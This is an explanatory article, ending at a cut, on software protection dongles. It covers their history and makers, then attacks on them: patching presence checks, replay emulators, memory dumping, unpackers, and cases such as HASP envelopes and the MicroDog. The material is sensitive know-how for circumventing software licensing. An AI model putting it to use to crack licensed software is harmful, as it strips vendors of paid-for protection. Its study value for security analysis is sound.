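# Software protection dongles: emulation, code execution inside the dongle, and tokens for model decryption keys

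## What a dongle is and how its protection can be defeated

A software protection dongle is a small device that must be plugged into a computer for a particular program to run. The vendor supplies one with each licence. The customer can copy the program's files freely but has only one dongle, so only one copy should work at a time. According to *Software Protection*, a university lecture course (Collberg, 2014), vendors had come to use dongles only for very expensive programs, because dongles add to the cost of distribution, their batteries run down and people lose them.

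Software vendors use a physical device for protection because a copy of a program works as well as the original. An early protection patent, reproduced on uspto.report, attributed the copying problem to floppy disks and cassettes, which let anyone copy a program in a few seconds, and described licence agreements as impossible to police on personal computers. To copy a physical device, someone has to build a second one, and if it contains a secret, they have to learn the secret first. The vendor wants the program to be as scarce as the device, so the protection depends on how firmly the two are tied together.

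### The first dongles and their makers

Neatorama's *Wacky Anti-Piracy Methods of Yore* (2009) names Wordcraft, a word processor for the Commodore PET computer, as the first program with a dongle, in 1980. Neatorama is a blog repeating another blog about three decades later, but printed sources from the time are consistent with the claim. O'Toole's *dongle* (2011) traces the word to *New Scientist* of 1 October 1981 and the October 1981 issue of *Byte*, and a British computer magazine mentioned in January 1982 that the word was coined in 1980. The *Byte* article also shows why vendors were interested. The game Microchess had sold more than 100,000 copies, but sales dried up after a PET users' group published a way to copy it, while Wordcraft's sales rose sharply once it had its dongle. Both anecdotes come from one journalist, who gives no figures for Wordcraft. A later story that the word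 honours an inventor called Don Gall came from the marketing department of Rainbow Technologies, according to the Wordorigins entry *dongle* (2020).

Rainbow made the Sentinel line of dongles. Its main rival was Aladdin, an Israeli company that made the HASP line and had, by its own account, been in business since 1985. SafeNet, an American network security company, acquired Sentinel when it closed its merger with Rainbow on 15 March 2004, as SafeNet (2004) reported to investors. SafeNet estimated that Sentinel was then a business of about $40 million. Aladdin Knowledge Systems reported total revenue of $81.8 million for 2005, close to 70% of it from HASP hardware. Vector Capital, the private equity firm that owned SafeNet, bought Aladdin on 24 March 2009, and SafeNet took over Vector's interest in Aladdin on 31 March 2010. Computerworld's *Aladdin* gives both dates, which explain why some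 company histories date the SafeNet purchase to 2009. Gemalto, a smart card maker, bought SafeNet in 2015. Thales, the French defence and electronics group, bought Gemalto in 2019 and now owns both lines.

### Best's processor, and the owner as attacker

The most ambitious design in the field is older than any known dongle. Robert M. Best, an inventor in Seattle, filed his first application on 13 December 1976 and another on 31 October 1977. The latter became US patent 4,168,396 on 18 September 1979. Best's *Microprocessor for executing enciphered programs* (1979) describes a chip that takes in an enciphered program one byte at a time and deciphers and executes each byte internally, so the plain program never exists outside the chip.

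The cipher mixes each byte with its address in memory. Let c be the enciphered byte, h and l the upper and lower halves of its address, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ secret tables that each replace one byte value with another. The plain byte is then

p = S₃( S₂( S₁(c) ⊕ h ) ⊕ l )

where ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. Without the address, the same instruction would look the same wherever it stood in the program, and a code-breaker could start from that. Each table is one arrangement of 256 values, so there are (256!)³ possible sets of tables, and every chip can have its own.

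In the full text on Google Patents, Best concedes that a patient analyst could reconstruct the program byte by byte, and he aims to make that more expensive than rewriting the program from scratch. He also insists that the chip must not execute unencrypted instructions from around the encrypted program, since that would let users patch it. He says decryption has to happen inside the chip because users can reach the wiring, which makes storing the decrypted program outside "futile".

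Software protection is difficult because the vendor has to defend the program against the owner of the computer it runs on, whereas most computer security defends the owner's machine against strangers. This computer is called the host, and its owner controls it completely. Collberg notes that such an adversary can examine, modify and copy the program. The owner can also stop it at any instruction, save the contents of memory to disk, record every exchange with the dongle, and restore the machine to an earlier state to try again, with no time limit and nobody watching.

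### What the dongle gives back

How much this protection helps the owner depends on what the dongle returns to the host. For example, a carpenter might use a hypothetical program, Roofcalc, to work out how thick a roof beam must be. He enters the span, the timber grade and the site's altitude. Roofcalc looks up the timber's strength in a table, computes the snow load with a formula and prints a thickness.

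The cheapest dongles return a yes or a stored number. When Roofcalc starts, it reads the port, finds the number its programmer stored in the dongle and continues. This presence check tests only whether the right dongle is attached. According to Display Daily's *Dongle*, the simplest of these dongles were a few wires that joined the port's data lines in a particular pattern, and others contained a memory chip.

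A better dongle contains a secret function and works by query and answer. Roofcalc sends a value, the dongle transforms it, and Roofcalc compares the result with the expected one or uses it in a later step. The HASP that Collberg describes could do this. He lists a small memory, a clock with a battery, a unique device identifier, a counter, a password, a pseudo-random number generator and an encryption engine with a fixed key. Maña, Lopez and colleagues note in *A Framework for Secure Execution of Software* (2004) that the program must be able to predict the answer. The vendor therefore has to put either a list of queries with their correct answers or the function itself into Roofcalc, where the owner can read it. A digital signature avoids this problem because a program can verify a signature without being able to produce one, but Roofcalc still checks the signature on the host.

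The vendor can also ship Roofcalc incomplete. He can encrypt the timber table and have the dongle return the plain version, or he can encrypt the entire finished program in a wrapper called an envelope, which decrypts it on the host when the dongle is present. Dongles are slow, so the dongle often unlocks only a short key, called the content key, and the host uses it to decrypt the bulk of the material. The content key is distinct from the permanent key, which stays in the dongle. The same method works for a film or for the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A key-holding dongle is one that keeps a cryptographic key inside and returns only the results of using it, whether those are answers to queries or decrypted files.

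The vendor can also move the snow-load formula out of Roofcalc and run it on the dongle's own processor. Roofcalc then sends the dongle an altitude and a span and receives one number. This is a code-executing dongle, and AppOnChip, now a Thales product, is a commercial example. SmartProt, an academic design by Maña and colleagues, gets around the small memory of such devices by keeping the protected sections of the program on the host in encrypted form. When the program reaches one, it sends the section to a smart card, which decrypts and executes it and keeps some of the intermediate results on the card. The key to those sections comes in a licence that the vendor has encrypted for one particular card, so customers can copy the program freely, but it is useless without a licensed card.

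### What a secure chip adds

All but the simplest dongles depend on the owner being unable to read what is inside. An ordinary microcontroller protects its contents poorly because it was designed to be cheap and easy to program, and a person with the right equipment can often read its memory. A secure chip, such as the one in a bank card, is a microcontroller built to resist this. Maña and colleagues list some of the defenses: protective layers over the circuits, scrambled memory addresses and data lines, tamper detectors, and circuits that erase the secrets when tampering is detected. The ST22 family, their example, also has sensors for voltage, clock frequency and temperature, because an attacker can cause useful errors by running a chip outside its normal range. A card with such a chip can generate its key pair internally, so the private key never exists anywhere else.

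This approach has two limits. First, the ST22 had at most 8 kilobytes of working memory and a clock of up to 30 MHz, which is enough for a snow-load formula but far too little for all of Roofcalc. Second, the chip makes attacks expensive, not impossible. Collberg divides attacks on smart cards into invasive ones, in which the attacker exposes the chip and probes its surface, and non-invasive ones, in which he measures its power consumption, radiation or timing while it works, or induces faults. Maña and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the power and timing attacks need the card's PIN, because they require many operations on chosen inputs. This helps a bank whose customer has lost his card, but it does little for a software vendor, because the attacker is the rightful holder and can run as many operations as he likes.

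### Five ways to defeat Roofcalc

Patching means changing the program so that it no longer needs the dongle. The owner finds the place where Roofcalc compares the dongle's number with the expected one and alters it so that Roofcalc continues whatever the result. Patching can defeat every presence check, and every query whose answer the program only compares, because the decision happens on the host. Maña and colleagues observe that the code that communicates with the port is easy to find, and that small programs called cracks then make the same change for people who could not do it themselves.

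*Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle* (Brant, 2026) describes a case at an accounting firm that still kept its books on a Windows 98 machine in 2026. Brant found that the checking routine exchanged signals with the parallel port for several seconds but took no input, so its result was always the same. A patch of a few bytes supplied that constant and replaced the dongle. The dongle protected a compiler that copied the same routine into every program it produced, so programs built with the patched compiler did not need the dongle either. Brant allows that the software company may be at fault, perhaps because it never used the dongle's capabilities.

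Vendors respond by scattering checks through the program, delaying the consequences of a failed check, and adding meaningless calls as decoys, all of which Collberg recommends. These measures slow the attacker, and researchers have tried to measure by how much, but the checks are still on the host, where he can find them. Patching alone fails when the patched program is missing something it needs. If the timber table is encrypted, or the snow-load formula is in the dongle, a copy of Roofcalc that skips the dongle will start but won't be able to calculate a thickness.

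The owner can also imitate the dongle with an emulator, which is software that gives the answers the dongle would give, so that Roofcalc runs unchanged without it. If the dongle only returns a stored number, recording one exchange is enough. If it uses query and answer, the owner can try replay, which is answering from a record of earlier exchanges. Replay works as long as Roofcalc draws its queries from a limited list. If Roofcalc sends fresh values each time, the emulator needs the secret function. A dongle that returns the same timber table or content key at every start is as easy to replay as one that returns a stored number.

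Collberg reproduces an advertisement from a seller of emulators for HASP4, HASP HL, Sentinel SuperPro, Hardlock and, according to the seller, anything else. The seller promises "100% perfect" results, but such promises are usually unreliable. The price of an emulator depended on the type of protection, not on the price of the program. This suggests that most of the work went into defeating each type of dongle, and that once someone had done it, an expensive program was no harder to free than a cheap one protected by the same type.

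Code-executing dongles are harder to emulate by replaying recorded answers, since a record covers only the altitudes and spans somebody has already tried. To handle other values, the copier must work out the formula from its inputs and outputs. Maña and colleagues consider this the most practical attack on such a design. They think it becomes impractical if the hidden functions are numerous, important and complex enough, but a single snow-load formula with two inputs meets none of these conditions.

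Several users can share one licence without breaking the dongle's protection, either by forwarding its traffic over a network or by all logging in to the machine that has it. This works against every kind of dongle described here, however well it protects its secrets, because the dongle is genuine and its answers are correct. To limit sharing, the vendor has to count sessions, users, or requests per hour. A slow device also limits sharing somewhat. The SmartProt card, for example, can execute only one protected section at a time.

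Extraction means getting the secret itself out of the dongle. A presence-check dongle has no secret to extract, because it sends its number at every check, but all the other types are vulnerable. A copier who extracts the secret function or the permanent key can build an emulator that answers every query correctly. One who extracts the snow-load formula can put the code back into Roofcalc, which then no longer needs a dongle. Extraction does not always require examining the chip under a microscope. Maña and colleagues criticise ABYSS, an earlier architecture that ran protected sections in a secure coprocessor, because it encrypted them under a key common to the processors. A dishonest user could produce a false section in the proper form, perhaps one that only sends out the data stored inside the coprocessor. Maña and colleagues conclude that the device must check who wrote the code before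 running it.

The damage from extracting a key depends on whether other copies use the same one. If each Roofcalc dongle has its own permanent key, extracting it lets the copier imitate only that dongle, which the vendor can block in the next release. But if the same content key decrypts the timber table in every copy sold, anyone who gets that key can decrypt them all.

The remaining attack needs no secret from inside the dongle. The carpenter runs Roofcalc once with the dongle attached, waits until the decrypted timber table is in memory, and saves it. Then he patches Roofcalc to read his saved table. Any dongle that releases decrypted code, decrypted data or a content key is exposed to this attack, however good its chip is. Maña and colleagues note that when a tamperproof processor decrypts a program before it runs, the decrypted code ends up in the computer's ordinary memory, where a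 simple memory dump recovers it.

Best ran into the same problem when he moved from a special processor to something cheaper. His *Cryptographic decoder for computer programs* (1984) describes a decoder chip that works beside a standard microprocessor, with the deciphered program in standard memory. According to the text on Google Patents, the chip deters copying by planting random errors in the program as it deciphers it, then correcting them on the data bus while the program runs. Anyone who copies the memory gets a broken program. But the corrected instructions still have to travel to an ordinary processor over the kind of wiring that Best had assumed in 1979 users could reach.

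When a dongle runs code internally, someone copying the software can record only the outputs, and each output is useful only when the same input comes up again.

A fair test of any dongle therefore assumes that the attacker has the program and its files, every byte that ever appeared in memory, and a full record of the traffic on the port. The test is what else he must obtain before his copy works without the dongle.

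## Presence checks: a 2011 experiment in removing them

A presence check fails that test because the owner already has everything he needs to remove it. Most evidence about how long removal takes is anecdotal. An exception is *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods* (2011). Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius, of Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, protected a small program with a commercial dongle and timed themselves breaking the protection.

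The researchers already thought a simple dongle was weak on its own. They wanted to know whether a vendor could make up for that weakness with ordinary software protection, and whether an inexperienced attacker could still defeat the combination with tools from the internet.

### The test program and the times

The experiment used the DLP-D, a USB dongle with a unique identification number and 128 bytes of memory for the vendor's data. It cannot run any part of a program. The test program read the identification number through the dongle's library, a set of ready-made functions for communicating with the device. It then compared the number with a copy in its own code and stayed locked if the two differed or no dongle was attached.

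They wrote the program in C++, C# and Java because each gives the attacker different material to work with. A C++ compiler produces machine code, which the attacker has to read instruction by instruction. C#, which runs on Microsoft's .NET platform, and Java are usually shipped in an intermediate form that a decompiler can turn back into something close to the original source.

The researchers then added two kinds of software protection. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard for a person to follow. Packing compresses or encrypts the finished program and adds a routine that restores it in memory each time it runs. Packing resembles the envelope described earlier, except that the unpacking routine doesn't need the dongle. The table shows about how many minutes Liutkevicius and colleagues spent on each version, with the protection product in brackets.

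| Protection | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongle alone | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Dongle and obfuscation | no result | 3 (Dotfuscator), 8 (Crypto Obfuscator) | 7 (ProGuard) |
| Dongle and packing | 15 (SoftwarePassport) | not broken (Crypto Obfuscator) | no result |

They also write that breaking the dongle alone can take a few hours in extreme cases, but none of their timings is that long.

### Why obfuscation did not help

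An attacker can patch out a presence check once he finds it, without understanding the rest of the program. Manufacturers publish the names of their library functions for programmers, so the attacker knows which names to look for.

An obfuscator can rename everything the programmer wrote, but it has to leave calls to the dongle's library unchanged, because the library is a separate file by someone else and the program finds its functions by name. In the Java version, ProGuard shortened the program's own names to single letters such as "a" and "b", but the library calls kept their names. The researchers traced those calls back to the check. In the C# version, the decompiled code still contained a call to a function named checkKey.

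With Dotfuscator, the C# program took about three minutes to break, two minutes less than with no obfuscation. This is probably because the researchers had practised on the same program and each figure comes from a single rough timing, so a difference of a few minutes means little, rather than because obfuscation made the work easier.

Packing is better in principle because it hides the names, along with everything else, until the program runs. SoftwarePassport also tried to block debuggers, which are tools for running a program step by step, but an existing debugger add-on got around this. The researchers could then have stepped through the program until it unpacked itself. Instead, they found an unpacker online for older versions of SoftwarePassport, and it worked. The whole job took about five minutes longer than breaking the C++ program that wasn't packed.

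Liutkevicius and colleagues broke every version except the packed C# one, which general-purpose tools could not decompile. They attributed the failure to lacking the right knowledge and tools, which may be right, but they did not show it. They recommend that vendors write their own packers, because almost every well-known packer has a matching unpacker, but concede that few vendors would pay for this.

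### How far the minutes can be trusted

Válbasas's 2011 master's thesis, *Aparatinės programų apsaugos metodų tyrimas ir paskirstytų skaičiavimų modelio panaudojimas apsaugos rakto*, which Liutkevicius supervised at the same university, also reports times for attacks on this model of dongle. Its times are much longer, at 2 minutes to 2 hours for the dongle alone, 30 minutes to 3 hours with obfuscation, and 50 minutes to 4 hours with packing. The ranges are identical for all three languages, which suggests that they are estimates rather than separate measurements. Parts of the thesis closely match the paper, so the two may partly describe the same work. Válbasas says that the method depends on the researcher's abilities.

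The two accounts differ by a factor of ten or more in places, but in both, every version the attacker broke took less than a day to break. Válbasas also packed the C# program, using SoftwarePassport, and lists it as broken. The one version in the paper that was not broken may therefore have held up more because of the choice of packer than because of packing itself.

In both cases the attackers were testing their own program, so they knew that it had a check, what the check compared and roughly what the code around it looked like. The program was also tiny. The C# version, which Válbasas prints in an appendix, only calls the checking function ten times in a loop and prints whether each check passed and how long it took. It had no other features that the attacker could break by accident.

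Few studies in this field time people attacking protected software. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and related techniques and found only 20 that included experiments with people performing tasks. Just seven papers both proposed a new technique and evaluated how an adversary might respond to it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the strength of a protection, so nobody can convert the attack times from Kaunas into a figure for another program.

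### What carries over to commercial programs

Larger programs with a presence check have the same weakness, because they still decide on the host and still have to communicate with an external device. According to Liutkevicius and colleagues, a vendor gains little by avoiding the manufacturer's library, because the program must then reach the dongle through operating system functions that Microsoft documents. An attacker can also locate the check by monitoring the traffic. Liutkevicius and colleagues cite a 2007 design by Jozwiak and colleagues for a hardware module that shows exactly when a program accesses its dongle, and they add that ordinary software for recording USB traffic would do the same.

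*License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy*, from the dongle vendor Thales, describes early dongles, which a program only had to detect, as "easy to break". Brant's patch of a few bytes, described earlier, removed such a check from a compiler that had been sold commercially.

The attack times don't carry over to commercial software, because the test program printed its result immediately and the attackers knew at once whether their patch had worked. A commercial vendor can delay that feedback. Roofcalc might check for the dongle at the start and again only when somebody prints a roof more than ten metres wide. A cracker who removed the first check would think he had finished, and the carpenter would run into the second one months later. Liutkevicius and colleagues dismiss the advice to scatter many calls through a program, saying that it adds only a few minutes to the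 attack. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because its ten calls came from one loop and were easy to deal with together.

Válbasas shows that the surrounding code can greatly affect how long it takes to find a dongle call. He later hid a call to another dongle in two small C++ programs. He needed about seven hours to find it in the program with a window and a button, and at most 20 minutes in the command-line program. He blames the extra code that Microsoft's development software generated for the window. But he attacked the windowed program first and recognised parts of it in the second, so practice accounts for some of the difference.

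Even a long delay may help the vendor little, because the person who cracks a program commonly passes the crack on to others, as Thales' *Types of Attack and Their Sentinel LDK Defense* notes. If a cracker spends 40 hours on Roofcalc and a thousand people use his patch, that is 2.4 minutes of work per user. The delay does help if most sales come in the weeks after a release, or if each new version needs a new patch and the cracker loses interest.

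### Putting a price on the protection

Piazzalunga, Salvaneschi and colleagues had tried to make such estimates systematic in 2007. Their article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, *Security Strength Measurement for Dongle-Protected Software*, proposed a model for measuring the strength of dongle-protected software, meant to express it as a sum of money that a vendor could understand. The article lists Eutronsec Infosecurity, a company in Treviolo, Italy, as its institution.

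Their model uses an attack tree together with catalogues of known attacks and defences. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, here a program that runs without its dongle, and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must complete together. In the usual way of costing such a tree, the attacker pays for every step on his route and chooses the cheapest route:

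strength = minimum over all routes of (the sum of the costs of the steps on that route)

This rule explains the Kaunas results. For the C++ program, finding and patching the call took about ten minutes. Packing added an unpacking step and brought the total to about 15. Obfuscation makes the program take longer to understand, but the quickest route skips that step, so the total hardly changes. A vendor who adds up the difficulty of every defence will therefore overestimate the protection. The tree can also lead to an overestimate if its author leaves out a quick route, such as downloading an unpacker.

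At an assumed 60 euros an hour, the 15 minutes of work needed to remove the check from the packed C++ program would have cost 15 euros. Válbasas put the price of a dongle at 57 to 230 litas, or roughly 17 to 67 euros, so removing the check would have cost slightly less than the cheapest dongle. Most commercial programs would take longer.

Piazzalunga and colleagues compared their model with field trials in which people tried to crack protected programs. Liutkevicius and colleagues report that the model's estimates were quite close to the trial results, but complain that Piazzalunga's article gives the defences used and the time spent cracking while omitting the details of the trials. Those details matter because cracking time depends heavily on the person. A model that fits one group of crackers could be far off for people with more experience, or for anyone who already has the right unpacker.

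### A first test of a code-executing dongle

Liutkevicius and colleagues believed that dongles able to run part of the program would be very hard to break. They named Rockey and Keylok as makers of such dongles but left testing to future work. Válbasas made a first attempt in May 2011 with his own prototype, not a commercial dongle. He used a programmable USB module called the Tmote Sky, which received two numbers from the program, calculated a result and sent it back for display.

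The function he meant to hide was

α^(ab) mod p

where the program supplies α and p, the module keeps a and b, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. This comes from the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key. With suitably large numbers, working out the exponent from the result is a hard mathematical problem.

He found the calls to the module in both of his C++ programs, but whenever he skipped or changed them, the program stopped with an error. He concluded that an attacker cannot defeat this type of protection simply by bypassing the call. That conclusion is reasonable for patching, and it is the main difference from the DLP-D, where skipping the check did not affect the program.

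He did not try other attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. He writes that α and p were stored in the main program. If they never change, the module returns the same result every time, and an attacker could defeat it by replaying one recorded answer.

The hidden function was also much simpler than he intended. His code for the module, printed in the appendix, uses the symbol "^" for the power. In the programming language C, that symbol means the bitwise exclusive-or, the operation in Best's cipher. With his values of 7 and 13 for a and b, the module actually calculated

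(α ⊕ 91) mod p

For α = 1000 and p = 60,000, the result is 947, and the exclusive-or of 947 and 1000 is the secret, 91. Anyone who guessed the form of the function could recover the secret from a single exchange. Válbasas never noticed this because he only tried to get around the module, without studying its responses.

A later thesis at the same university, Kreickamas's *Programų apsaugos, naudojant lustines korteles, metodo sudarymas ir tyrimas* (2013), left the question open. Kreickamas moved the most valuable parts of a program into a smart card, which decrypted and executed them. He tested the method's speed and found that the protected program ran about four times slower than the unprotected one.

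## HASP and Sentinel: secret answers and the emulators that gave them

The dongle in the Kaunas experiment only returned stored data, while Válbasas's prototype calculated part of the program's output. HASP and Sentinel dongles mostly fall between these two. They contain a secret function, and a vendor can write a program that needs the function's answers. Patching out the calls to the dongle also removes those answers, so a copier may find it easier to imitate the dongle than to change the program.

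### Passwords, memory and a secret function

Collberg illustrates a HASP with a few lines of Java. Every call to his model dongle must include a password. With the right password, a program can read or write 127 memory cells, get the dongle's identifier or the time, or have a value encoded. The model encodes a value by exclusive-or with a fixed key, presumably to keep the example short. A real dongle would need a stronger encoding, because anyone could recover this key by taking the exclusive-or of one query and its answer.

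The password stops other people's programs from using the dongle. It offers little protection against the owner, because Roofcalc has to supply the password from the owner's computer. Sentinel LDK, the current software for both product lines, uses a Vendor Code for this purpose. According to Thales' *Elements of Sentinel LDK Protection*, someone who learns the code can use the dongle's functions but cannot create licences or remove an envelope.

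Vendors store licence terms, customer names, program variables and fragments of code in the memory. Sentinel dongles keep licence terms in a segment that the program can read but not overwrite, so that a user can't turn a licence for ten runs into a permanent one. But anything Roofcalc reads from the memory is copied to the host, where the owner can save it. The memory is also small, at 224 bytes in one current Sentinel HL model.

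The secret function is then the main remaining obstacle. HASP dongles up to the HASP4 used a function of Aladdin's own design, which crackers who analysed it considered weak. The next generation, HASP HL, has an engine for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the US standards institute adopted in 2001. The design of AES is public, so its security depends entirely on the key. The dongle's AES keys are 128 bits long and never leave the device.

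The vendor prepares a query to such a dongle during development. Roofcalc's programmer takes 16 bytes from the timber table, perhaps the strength of one grade of spruce, and has a dongle encrypt them. He then replaces the original values in the program with the encrypted ones. Thales' *Encrypting and Decrypting Data Buffers* describes this approach, with encryption during development and decryption while the program runs.

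On the carpenter's computer, Roofcalc opens a session with the dongle and sends it the 16 encrypted bytes. The dongle decrypts them with its internal key and returns the strength of the spruce, which Roofcalc uses to calculate the beam's thickness. A cracker finds no comparison to patch, and removing the call to the dongle makes Roofcalc print a useless result.

Thales tells vendors to do more than check that the dongle is present, but notes that this takes planning, because the encrypted data must exist before the program can send it. The vendor therefore fixes the query before shipping the program.

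### How an enveloped program starts

Many vendors would rather not change their source code. The envelope lets them protect a finished program in seconds, according to Thales' *The Sentinel Envelope* (2026), and a distributor can use it without having the source.

When the carpenter starts an enveloped Roofcalc, the code that the envelope added runs first. It looks for debuggers and tries to log in to a licence on the dongle. If the login succeeds, the code uses the dongle's encryption to decrypt Roofcalc, or parts of it, in the computer's memory, and then Roofcalc starts. The added code keeps running in the background and queries the dongle at intervals the vendor sets, so Roofcalc stops if the carpenter pulls the dongle out.

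Thales says the protection is weakest where the original program meets the added code. A cracker who separates the two has an unprotected program. His method may work on only that program, or on every program with the same envelope, which is much worse for the maker. The Sentinel envelope therefore generates different protective code each time, moves pieces of the original program into that code, and decrypts some functions only when the program is about to use them. The last measure is meant to prevent anyone from saving the whole program from memory at once.

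An attacker can still save the program in pieces, because each function has to be in ordinary memory, decrypted, when the processor executes it. The time this takes depends on the number of functions and how well the envelope hinders debuggers, not on the strength of the dongle's cipher.

SafeNet's *Best Practices in Creating High Level Application Security*, a 2005 white paper, admitted that developers short of time might use only the wrapper, and that this was easier to attack than protection built into the source code. Developers can combine the two, but then they have to do the source-code work that the wrapper was supposed to save them.

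### Where an emulator gets its answers

To query the dongle, Roofcalc calls the maker's library, which passes the query to a driver, the system software that operates the device. The driver sends the query to the dongle through the port, and the answer returns the same way.

An emulator usually takes the driver's place. Roofcalc and its library send the same messages as before and receive answers in the right form, so a cracker doesn't have to change either. Every program that uses the same family of dongles also uses the same driver. Once someone has written an emulator for the family, cracking another program may require only a file with the contents of its dongle.

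Thales distinguishes two kinds of emulator. The first only records and replays calls, and the copier needs a genuine dongle for a while to make it. The second also reproduces the dongle's encryption, which requires the dongle's secret.

How far a recording goes depends on the number of different queries. If Roofcalc contains 500 encrypted blocks of 16 bytes, the emulator has to store each block and its answer:

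500 × (16 + 16) bytes = 16,000 bytes

This is 16 KB, less than a small photograph. If the program might send any 32-bit number and expects a 32-bit answer, a complete table has 2³² entries. The query can serve as the position in the table, so the emulator only needs to store the four-byte answers:

2³² × 4 bytes ≈ 17 GB

A cheap memory stick can hold that. Filling it is harder, because the genuine dongle has to supply every answer. At an assumed 100 answers a second it would take about 500 days. For AES, which works on blocks of 128 bits, the complete table would need

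2¹²⁸ × 16 bytes ≈ 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes

or more than 10²⁷ drives of one terabyte each. Nobody will ever make this table.

But nobody needs it to copy Roofcalc, which sends only 500 of the possible blocks. The 16 KB table covers those 500, whether the dongle uses AES or Collberg's exclusive-or. AES stops the copier from calculating answers he hasn't seen, but it doesn't help when the program always sends the same set of blocks and he can see the answer to each one once.

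Guardant, a Russian dongle maker, calls this one of the most common mistakes in designing protection. Developers usually write a few queries and use all of them within a short time, so they are easy to record. Guardant recommends using as many queries as possible and spreading them over months.

Spreading them out slows down a copier who only records the dongle's answers. Suppose Roofcalc picks 10 of its 500 blocks at random each time it starts. After 100 recorded starts, the copier has still missed about 13.3% of the blocks, and his emulator can answer all ten queries in only about one start in four. After 300 starts, he has nearly all the blocks, and the emulator works about 98% of the time. A more determined copier can avoid this wait by locating all 500 blocks in Roofcalc's files and having a genuine dongle decrypt them in one sitting.

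### Why fresh queries are not enough

Roofcalc could instead generate a new random query each time, so that no recording contains it. But it would then have no stored answer to compare with the dongle's, and it can't safely contain the AES key needed to compute one.

Roofcalc could ask the dongle to encrypt a random value and decrypt the result, then check that the original value comes back. An emulator can pass this test with any reversible function, even one that returns the value unchanged. A digital signature is a much better test. In the version that SafeNet described, the program generates a random message, the dongle signs it with a private key, and the program checks the signature with the matching public key. An emulator can't pass this test with a table of recorded answers. But the test only shows that the dongle is genuine, and Roofcalc still relies on a comparison on the host,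 which a cracker can patch.

The answers Roofcalc needs in order to work, such as the timber data, are usually fixed before sale, so a copier can record them. The vendor can defeat recording by having Roofcalc send fresh queries, but Roofcalc usually only checks those answers, and a copier can patch out the check. If the vendor uses both methods, the copier must both record and patch, which takes more work but no new technique.

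Data the user creates can be both new to the dongle and necessary to the program. If Roofcalc has the dongle encrypt the carpenter's project files, for example, no recording of the dongle's earlier answers will cover next year's projects. An emulator with its own key could still encrypt and decrypt those files consistently, and the carpenter would notice only when he tried to open a file made with the genuine dongle. AppOnChip makes the answers depend on new input more thoroughly, by running pieces of the program inside a Sentinel dongle.

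Guardant similarly concludes that an emulator becomes extremely hard to write only when the program and dongle exchange data that nobody can look up or calculate beforehand. Few programs have much data of this kind.

### What crackers and emulator sellers achieved

One cracker described an attack on the HASP envelope in *De-Hasping, zip cracking and other marvels*, an essay that appears to date from the late 1990s. It discusses Windows 95 and version 4 of the HASP software, and a disc image labelled 2000 contains a copy titled *Pushing the Envelope with HASP*. The cracker wanted to open a set of Waves audio plug-ins without the dongle.

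The author did not crack the plug-ins and wrote that doing so without the dongle would take a long time. They did remove the envelope from one other program, apparently a HASP installation utility, and it ran. The author wrote that the method should work for most enveloped files, but acknowledged that one test program was not enough and that they had been unable to find more.

The essay is better evidence of how the envelope was designed than of how many programs were exposed. In the version it describes, the envelope formed its decryption key from the dongle's answers to two fixed queries, 16 bytes in all, so a replay table for that program would need only two rows. This may be why a group called Radium, which did have the dongle, had already cracked the Waves plug-ins. The essay's author guessed that someone without the dongle could reconstruct the key by hand in a couple of weeks, because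 so much of a program's code is predictable, but nobody seems to have tested this.

HASP HL's switch to AES should have ended attacks on the function itself, and one seller's advertisement suggests that it partly did. The advertised emulator supported HASP3 and HASP4, but it supported HASP HL "in HASP4 mode only". HASP HL dongles could evidently still answer in the old way, so vendors could ship them with programs written for HASP4. If the advertisement was accurate, the emulator could imitate the old function but not the AES engine. A vendor who bought the new dongles but did not rewrite his program's calls was therefore still using the protection that crackers had already defeated.

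Sellers advertised emulators openly. Commsrisk's *Piracy Workarounds Can Turn You Upside Down*, apparently from early 2015, is by David Leshem, who had worked for a company that protected its software with HASP. When he searched Google for SafeNet, the fifth result was a company offering replacements for SafeNet's dongles. It promised a "100% working alternative" and said it operated from Mauritius because the island had no law against reverse engineering. Making an emulator was harder, at least for some. Leshem also recalls a Chinese telephone company that called his employer's support line for help because it couldn't crack the HASP on a borrowed copy of the software.

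Some emulator customers had paid for their software. Montoro (2008), in *Initial comment to the 2008 Notice of Inquiry*, asked the US Copyright Office to let people bypass dongles that were damaged, incompatible with newer systems or dependent on obsolete hardware. He had a commercial interest, since his Florida company took orders at an address ending in donglefree.com. So did the trade association SIIA, whose members included the dongle makers Rainbow and Aladdin. It had called an earlier submission of his "offensive and self-serving" and objected to his premise that dongle makers sell faulty devices and then fail to support them. Still, a paying customer does need an emulator if the dongle has failed and its maker no longer exists. The same emulator works equally well for someone who never paid.

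### The MicroDog in 2013

The MicroDog was a cheaper dongle that SafeNet had taken over from RainbowChina. *pwning a SafeNET Microdog* (2013) explains unusually clearly how much an emulator can do when its author has not recovered the secret function.

The dongle had 200 bytes of memory and a function that turned an input of 1 to 63 bytes into a four-byte answer. The vendor could choose among 16,777,216 variants of the function by setting three bytes of the memory. The dongle maker's library added several layers of disguise to the messages between the program and the driver.

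The author wrote a software replacement for the driver, and the library accepted it. The replacement reported that a dongle was present, returned the contents of a simulated memory and enforced a simulated password. The author substituted an ordinary checksum for the secret function, which gave four-byte answers in the right form but with the wrong values, because the real calculation took place in hardware that the author had not analysed. The author proposed recording correct answers from a genuine dongle and designed a table for replaying them.

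A program that only checked for the MicroDog's presence would therefore have run without it, but one that used the dongle's answers would have run only for the queries in the table. The author needed time to understand the disguised messages, and after that the disguise gave no protection, but the function in the chip remained secret.

The large number of variants didn't help much either. A table made for one vendor's program won't work for another's, but someone copying a single program only has to record that program's variant. The function accepts inputs of up to 63 bytes, but that doesn't matter if the program only ever sends a few dozen different inputs. The author considered 32-bit answers weak on their own and said the maker did not intend programs to rely on the function alone.

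### Encrypting the connection

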